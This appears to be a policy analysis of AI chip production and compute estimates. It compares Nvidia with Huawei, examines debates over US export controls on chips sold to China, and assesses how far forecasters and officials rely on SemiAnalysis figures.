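Epoch AI found a 25-fold gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei, which comes from both the number of chips and their speed. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei will make, each with roughly seven times the processing power of one of Huawei's Ascend chips. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

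The gap per chip will probably grow to about 17 times in 2027. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's manufacturing improvements will supply only a small part of that gain. The rest has to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make defects more costly. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which it calls LogicFolding, but this will not reach the Ascend line until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

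Huawei does better when its customers can use many chips together, as in CloudMatrix. Its next system connects 8,192 chips, but they cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, so the sum of their peak speeds will predict real performance less accurately than it did for CloudMatrix.

Huawei's total output also depends on China's memory industry. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This forecast relies on SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT managed twice as many, Huawei might reach 2 percent. An error of that size would double the number of chips available to Chinese companies, though Huawei's total output would still be far below Nvidia's.

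### Selling chips and withholding them

Supporters of selling argue that every chip Nvidia sells in China leaves Huawei with less money and fewer developers writing software for Ascend. Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lutnick gave a more immediate reason in 2025, when he said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart China's exports of rare earths and magnets.

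Huawei's own statements lend the argument some support. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But Xu was promoting his company's product, and American and Chinese restrictions had left Nvidia with few legal sales there.

Opponents answer that China would gain far more computing power than Huawei would lose in sales. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) after the H200 decision, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. McGuire thought Huawei's weakness was evidence that "the controls are working".

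The same dispute had arisen two months earlier over the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. It would have had half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price, so a Chinese company could have matched a B300 by buying two. SemiAnalysis opposed selling it for this reason. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 under a fully enforced ban, but only about 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A. Trump declined to allow B30A sales and later approved the H200.

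Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell. If a memory shortage means that Huawei sells everything it makes, Nvidia's sales take little business from it and give China more chips. The evidence from 2026 favours opponents of the sales, since Huawei said it could not keep up with demand. That could change as CXMT expands its memory production. SemiAnalysis accepted that Washington should offer better chips once China can mass-produce chips that compete with Nvidia's H20 line.

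Both sides of the dispute misjudged how China would respond. McGuire called its refusal of weaker Nvidia chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and the Institute for Progress expected China's restrictions on buying them to be short-lived. SemiAnalysis predicted that China would lift the restrictions once Huawei ran out of HBM. But when Washington allowed sales of the much better H200, China turned most of them away to protect demand for its own chips. This also weakens Huang's case for selling, because permission to sell did little to keep China dependent on Nvidia.

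If every chip the Commerce Department approved by May had been an H200 and had reached China, the total would have roughly equalled Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The H200s that actually entered the mainland equal about 5 percent of that output.

### Which figures came from SemiAnalysis

McGuire cited SemiAnalysis for an estimate that Huawei would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. In the September post, SemiAnalysis gave 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so he seems to have applied the 2026 forecast to 2025. He then tested a scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published almost exactly that number. The mistake has little effect on his conclusion, because even in that scenario Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing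 power as Nvidia.

The Institute for Progress named SemiAnalysis as the source of its highest estimate for 2025 and of the predicted fall in 2026. Its figure of 275,000 chips made with Chinese HBM in 2026 is the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range, so it probably came from there too. But for the 31-to-1 ratio, the institute assumed Chinese production equal to about 835,000 910Cs instead of using that low figure.

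That assumption matters much more under a ban than under open sales. Doubling the assumed figure would cut the American advantage under a ban from 31 times to about 15 times. With B30A sales, it would reduce the advantage only from 4 times to about 3.5 times, because most of China's new computing power would come from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress's case against selling therefore does not depend on an exact count of Huawei's chips.

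CSIS published its analysis of DeepSeek and Huawei in March 2025, before either of SemiAnalysis's posts, so its Huawei figures cannot have come from those posts. Moolenaar took the number of chips in CloudMatrix from SemiAnalysis, but cited Reuters for the "nearly three million chips" that TSMC had made for Huawei. Those chips were dies, and each 910C needs two.

### Where H200 policy stands

As of early December 2026, the US government still appears to allow H200 sales to China under licence, but Nvidia isn't selling any. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the company was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At around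 $25,000 per chip, that would be nearly 100,000 H200s, more than twice the number thought to have entered the mainland. Chinese buyers may be keeping the rest outside the mainland, as Beijing requires.

Nvidia ended the shipments days after Huang stepped down as chief executive in November. The U.S. government had spent much of the year trying to increase them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

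The US government has since issued a rule on the sale and rental of advanced chips outside China. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the restrictions. It limits rentals to Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. SemiAnalysis had argued in 2025 that renting chips to Chinese companies abroad was safer than selling to them, because Washington could cut off access later.

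## Cluster forecasts and the risk of relying on one private source

Forecasters also use SemiAnalysis's figures to predict how large AI clusters will become, and from that, how soon AI could do the work of human researchers. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would reach that level by 2027. Much of the essay extends existing compute trends to the end of the decade.

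### The forecast in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and projects that training clusters will grow about 3.2-fold each year. His projection rises from the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in 2022 to 100,000 in 2024, a million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. He takes the growth rate from Epoch AI. He bases the starting point on SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others, who estimated that OpenAI used 25,000 A100s.

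The forecast depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If OpenAI had used half as many A100s, each milestone would arrive about seven months later. But if clusters only doubled every year, the largest in 2030 would equal 2.6 million H100s instead of 100 million.

Aschenbrenner also cites SemiAnalysis for an H100's power needs, about 1,400 watts including cooling, networking and storage. He uses 1,000 watts in his own calculation because he expects chips to become more efficient. With his figure, the 2030 cluster would use about 20 percent of the electricity the United States produces, compared with almost 30 percent with SemiAnalysis's figure. His chip supply figures come from his own estimate of Nvidia's sales and from trade press reports of TSMC's capacity.

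His argument about China relies more on SemiAnalysis. He links to its posts on SMIC's ability to make advanced chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and China's dependence on foreign HBM. He concluded that Chinese chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that China might afford enough of them for a trillion-dollar cluster, but he called the number of chips SMIC could make a "critical open question". Production turned out to matter more than price, since Epoch AI's 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei comes partly from how few chips Huawei can produce.

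### How large the clusters turned out to be

By June 2025, a year after the essay, the trend implied a cluster of about 300,000 H100s. The largest clusters that companies had disclosed were a third to half that size. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was training its Llama 4 model on more than 100,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI had switched on 100,000 in July 2024 and planned to double that.

Chip production stayed closer to the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the industry to make the equivalent of 5 to 10 million H100s in 2024 and to double its output every year. The research firm Dell'Oro counted more than five million AI training chips at large American cloud companies in 2024. For 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley projected that AI processors would use 688,000 wafers, enough for about 12 million chips. Those wafers would be 14 percent of the advanced capacity that Aschenbrenner thought TSMC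 had, which roughly matches his trend.

This evidence came from company statements and other analysts, so it tests the forecast independently of SemiAnalysis. But it mostly tests Aschenbrenner's growth rates, not the figures he took from the firm.

Chip production can grow faster than the largest cluster because companies don't connect all their chips together. According to Aschenbrenner, Meta was buying 350,000 H100s in 2024 but had only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters. Most of the others were for running finished models.

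Outsiders can check a claimed cluster against its power supply, using the permits and satellite images described earlier. At 1,400 watts each, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts (MW), so a 50MW site cannot power them all. A 300MW site could power about 214,000, but the owner may have filled only half of it. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips work together on one job.

Companies are making this harder by spreading a single job over several sites. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that all the major American AI companies were turning to this method. They put the largest clusters at about 100,000 GPUs and the largest known Chinese ones at a third of that. They also warned that China had enough chips, scattered among many owners, to build the world's largest cluster within a year. A satellite could find such a cluster once it was built, but could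 not count the scattered chips beforehand.

SemiAnalysis tracks data centres site by site. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, used this data to estimate that companies were building about three gigawatts of capacity in Malaysia, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Anyone with the list of sites could check this total against local permits, but the list is in SemiAnalysis's paid model.

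### Epoch AI's checks on Nvidia and TSMC

Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis much less for its Nvidia estimates than for its Huawei estimates. It divides Nvidia's reported revenue from AI hardware by an estimated price per chip, so a lower price means a higher chip count. SemiAnalysis is one of several sources for the price. SemiAnalysis's estimates for an H100 ranged from $20,000 to $24,000, while CNBC reported that analysts generally put it between $25,000 and $40,000. Epoch AI settled on $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

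In late 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed Nvidia's chip sales outside China up to October, giving four million for Hopper and six million for Blackwell. The Blackwell figure counted dies, and each chip contains two, so it amounts to three million chips.

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Huang's total | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
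| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The combined total is so close because the two errors nearly cancel out. They cancel less well when measured in processing power, because one Blackwell has more than twice as much as a Hopper. The Blackwell row is the fairer test, since Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly because of Huang's statement. An error of 15 percent is small for an outside estimate, and Epoch AI published enough of its working for readers to look for the cause.

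Epoch AI has also tested SemiAnalysis's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers directly against its own. Epoch AI calculated its counts by dividing TSMC's revenue from these wafers by an assumed price of $20,000 each. The last column below shows the average wafer price at which this method would give SemiAnalysis's count.

| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI | Epoch AI higher by | Price that matches SemiAnalysis |
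|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First quarter | 215,000 | 244,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second quarter | 285,000 | 302,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third quarter | 300,000 | 332,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth quarter | 385,000 | 400,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

TSMC publishes the revenue but not the price per wafer, which varies by customer and process version. Epoch AI considers $17,000 to $22,000 likely, so a slightly higher price would explain most of the difference. The method cannot show which count is right, but it would expose a big mistake. If SemiAnalysis had counted 600,000 wafers in the fourth quarter, TSMC would have had to sell them for about $13,000 each, which is below Epoch AI's range.

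The check is also only partial because it covers all 3-nanometre wafers, whatever chips TSMC's customers made from them, and excludes Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells, which TSMC makes with an older process. SemiAnalysis can evidently count TSMC's wafers well, which is some reason to trust its other work. But DeepSeek and Huawei publish nothing about their chips comparable to TSMC's detailed quarterly accounts.

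### Objections to relying on SemiAnalysis

Critics can point out that nobody outside the firm and its customers can inspect its models. Its free posts also tend to give single numbers rather than ranges. For example, a reader who sees its figure of 805,000 Huawei Ascends for 2025 cannot tell whether the firm would have been surprised by 600,000. Epoch AI, by contrast, gives low, middle and high values for many of its inputs.

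SemiAnalysis could answer that it earns its money by selling the models, and that publishing them might expose its sources. Some of its free posts contain enough detail for readers to redo the calculation. For example, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that SMIC's first factory for 7-nanometre chips could process 30,000 wafers a month. They assumed that it would have 15 advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, each printing 165 layers an hour, and that each wafer would need 60 layers.

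Those assumptions give 29,700 wafers in a 30-day month, but only if the machines never stop. The result may still be reasonable, because the authors cautiously halved the speed that the manufacturer claims. Readers can spot the missing downtime because the authors showed their working. The figure of 15 machines is harder to check. The authors wrote that they had "heard" it, and they described some of their other information about SMIC as rumours.

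Another concern is that many of the firm's customers, such as chipmakers and investors, gain or lose money when export rules change. This does not show that any customer has influenced an estimate. Customers also have opposing interests, since chipmakers want high prices and cloud providers want low ones, and all of them need accurate forecasts.

SemiAnalysis has criticised companies that might buy its research. It accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of "regulatory capture" over the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, it used chip equipment makers' own accounts to show that export controls had harmed the companies less than their supporters in Congress claimed.

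Paying customers are more likely to catch errors in some figures than in others. An investor who relies on a bad forecast of Nvidia's sales will find out when Nvidia reports its results. DeepSeek does not report how many GPUs it has, so customers are unlikely to catch a mistake in an estimate of that number. The figures that matter most to export policy are often just as hard to check.

SemiAnalysis also campaigns for tighter controls. The 2023 post on SMIC, subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed", listed more than a dozen further restrictions that could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks". By October 2024, Patel and colleagues were calling the existing controls "effective" but wanted updates and stronger enforcement. In April 2025, they said they had been "consistently sounding the alarm" about SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. In its September 2025 forecast for Huawei, the firm judged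 that the controls were working well enough to cause a severe memory shortage.

Washington banned the A800 and H800 a month after the 2023 post and restricted HBM in December 2024. These changes are a possible reply to a critic who might say that the verdict changed while the recommendation stayed the same. In 2023 Patel and colleagues had also predicted that Huawei and SMIC would have a 5-nanometre chip by 2025 or 2026 "if nothing changes". Because the rules did change, that forecast can't be scored.

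SemiAnalysis favours export controls, but a reader can't infer from this whether its estimates are too high or too low. A supporter of controls can argue that they need tightening if Huawei makes many chips, or that they work and should stay if it makes few. Checking the inputs makes more sense than guessing at a bias.

News coverage can also make one estimate look like several. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* repeated SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 Ascends. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* did too, but described it as the number of 910Cs that Huawei's suppliers could make with enough memory. SemiAnalysis had meant the number of Ascends of all types that Huawei would ship. A reader who found these two articles and Epoch AI's rounded 800,000 might think the number had independent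 support.

The same thing happened with Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI found "relative consensus" that an H100 cost in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025, but one of the reports behind this was a Financial Times article that quoted SemiAnalysis. Huang's statement that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from four million Hoppers is better support because it comes from the seller and implies an average of $25,000. All these publications named SemiAnalysis, so readers can trace the figures. Repeating an estimate doesn't make it wrong, but it adds no evidence for it.

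### Why people use the figures anyway

The alternative to a SemiAnalysis estimate is often a worse estimate. An official who refused to use private figures for Huawei's 2025 output would have had to rely on the Commerce Department's much lower count or do without an estimate.

The firm also breaks its estimates into parts that others can dispute separately. Epoch AI could accept one part of the firm's forecast and revise the others because the firm had separated Huawei's sources of memory. The Commerce Department gave only a total, so others could not revise it part by part.

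SemiAnalysis also quickly works out what a rule means in practice. Two days after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, Patel and colleagues calculated that a country's cap of about 50,000 H100s would allow only 13,166 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. One company could use up a country's allowance with a single cluster costing around $1 billion. Anyone can check this calculation because it uses the published rule and the chips' advertised speeds.

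### Public ways to count compute

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the US government some of the data it lacks if the Trump administration had enforced it. Companies with general approval to install chips abroad would have had to send BIS an inventory every six months. Companies with approval for a single country would have had to name their customers as well.

SemiAnalysis complained that an inventory of this kind would force cloud companies to monitor what customers did on clusters of 10,000 or more GPUs, which would end confidentiality. The inventory could also miss chips, because SemiAnalysis expected smugglers to split their orders among shell companies, and small buyers would only have had to notify BIS.

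Researchers can build public datasets without waiting for a law. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates how many chips each large company holds, and anyone can download and reuse it. Open data makes it easier to see where a number came from, but this dataset still relies partly on other analysts. It also records who owns the chips rather than who uses them, and most leading AI developers use chips that belong to someone else.

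Chipmakers could remove much of the guesswork themselves. Huang's two totals gave Epoch AI a better check on its Nvidia model than any price estimate had. If Congress required Nvidia to report its unit sales by chip generation and country every quarter, analysts would no longer have to infer them from revenue. These reports would not cover Huawei or show where smuggled Nvidia chips ended up.

BIS could compare SemiAnalysis's paid data on smuggled chips with its own export licence records, which outsiders cannot see. It could then publish the size of any discrepancy without naming the firm's sources or the licence holders.
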